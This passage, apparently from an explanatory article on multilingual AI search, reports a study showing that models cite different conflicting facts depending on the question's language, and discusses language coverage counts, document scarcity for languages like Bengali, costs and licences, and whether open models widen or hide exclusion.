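The researchers then inserted a conflicting version of the fact into the English article. In one case, the Japanese article said that the businessman Shintaro Tsuji had given an interview to TV Tokyo, and the altered English article named Nippon TV. The models gave the non-English article's version more often when the question was in that article's language, by an average of 55.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 cited the non-English article for 90% of questions in that article's language and for 20% of the same questions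 in English. Two people who ask the same system the same question in different languages could get different facts, even with the same documents available, and not learn that the sources disagree.

The result held when the researchers swapped the two versions of the fact, and in a smaller test that added four web pages to the two articles. To check whether embeddings could explain it, they used the internal vectors of the three small open models to measure how much closer the question was to the article in its own language than to the other article. This difference predicted which article the model cited in only 5 of 30 comparisons. Embeddings from a separate search model might behave differently, but the main experiment involved no search, since every model received both articles.

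Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of such conflicts reduced the difference from 63 points to less than 2. But the training taught the model to give the original version of the fact, and in ordinary use perhaps nobody knows which version is right. Ki and colleagues argue that a system should then tell the user about the disagreement. This only works if the search finds both documents and the model mentions both.

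### What equal access would require

The most basic condition is that the model covers the user's language. Product pages often describe coverage with a phrase such as "100+ languages", but people speak about 7,000. The table shows how much a language count depends on what it measures.

| What the number counts | Languages |
|---|---|
| Spoken in the world | about 7,000 |
| In the last stage of pretraining for IBM's Granite R2 backbone | more than 1,800 |
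| In the largest collection used by Michail and colleagues to test embeddings | 275 |
| Supported by Cohere's Embed 5, according to the company | more than 100 |
| With training pairs made for search in Granite R2 | 52 |
| In MIRACL, with questions from native speakers | 18 |

Counting languages exaggerates the number of people left out, because the hundred largest languages include the first or second language of most of the world's population. But even a language listed as supported may have had no search training and no realistic test. It would be more useful to list which languages have had search training and which have been tested realistically, along with their scores.

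AI systems also need to work well for the ways people actually phrase their questions. The Bengali results show that one average can combine excellent results for experts with very poor ones for farmers. Differences in spelling or dialect, and mixing two languages in one sentence, may cause similar gaps, and many benchmarks include few examples of these.

Some languages need more tokens than others for the same document, which can make it several times as expensive to process. A model that runs on local hardware helps where connections are slow or a clinic cannot send patients' questions abroad. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 runs on a phone, so it suits both situations if it works well enough in the language. A model that is free to download is still of limited use to a small business if its licence allows only research, as is the case with the Twi model from Annan and colleagues.

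Finally, a search can only find useful material if someone has written it. Ki and colleagues list about 437,000 Wikipedia articles for Korean, with 80 million speakers, and 64,000 for Bengali, with 337 million. That is about 29 times as many articles per speaker for Korean, or about 20 times using Reza and colleagues' figure of 237 million Bengali speakers. Medical sources are even more uneven. In the exam study, 19% of the evidence from English searches came from the research database PubMed and 11% from Wikipedia, while searches in the other languages returned almost nothing from either.

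Search across languages can make up for some of this, since a Bengali speaker can use an English medical article if the system finds it and explains it in Bengali. But it cannot supply mainly local facts, such as which pesticides are legal in Bangladesh. The farming publications date from 1999 to 2024, so a search can also find the right page and still return outdated advice.

### Wider access or hidden exclusion?

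Open multilingual models have arguably widened access. A developer can now download a model that works across dozens of languages, adapt it on one GPU and run it without paying for each search. Before 2023, few products offered anything comparable outside English. Open models can also do well on medical questions outside English. When given evidence in both languages, MedGemma, an open model with 27 billion parameters, answered 81% of the Basque questions and 78% of the Kazakh ones correctly. It scored 77% in English without evidence.

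The opposing argument is that rising average scores hide how little some people gain. A large improvement in Swahili barely raises the score on the main multilingual benchmark, and on African languages the newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B does worse overall than the older multilingual E5. Exclusion can also do more harm as AI improves for everyone else. If schools, clinics and government offices replace staff or printed guides with chatbots, people whose language the chatbots handle badly may lose access to those services.

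The first account is accurate for languages such as Polish, Indonesian and probably Basque, which have good models and some documents. The second fits Oromo and Wolof better. It also applies by default to most of the world's languages, because nobody has measured how well search works in them.

The largest gap in the evidence is how these differences affect users. Benchmarks measure how often a system finds a passage marked as relevant or picks the right answer, but not how often a person notices a wrong answer, asks again or acts on it. A service could measure the effect on users by randomly assigning them to one of two embedding models and comparing how many solved their problem in each language. Usage records alone would be misleading, because someone who gets poor answers in Yoruba may switch to English or stop asking, and the records would then undercount dissatisfied Yoruba speakers.
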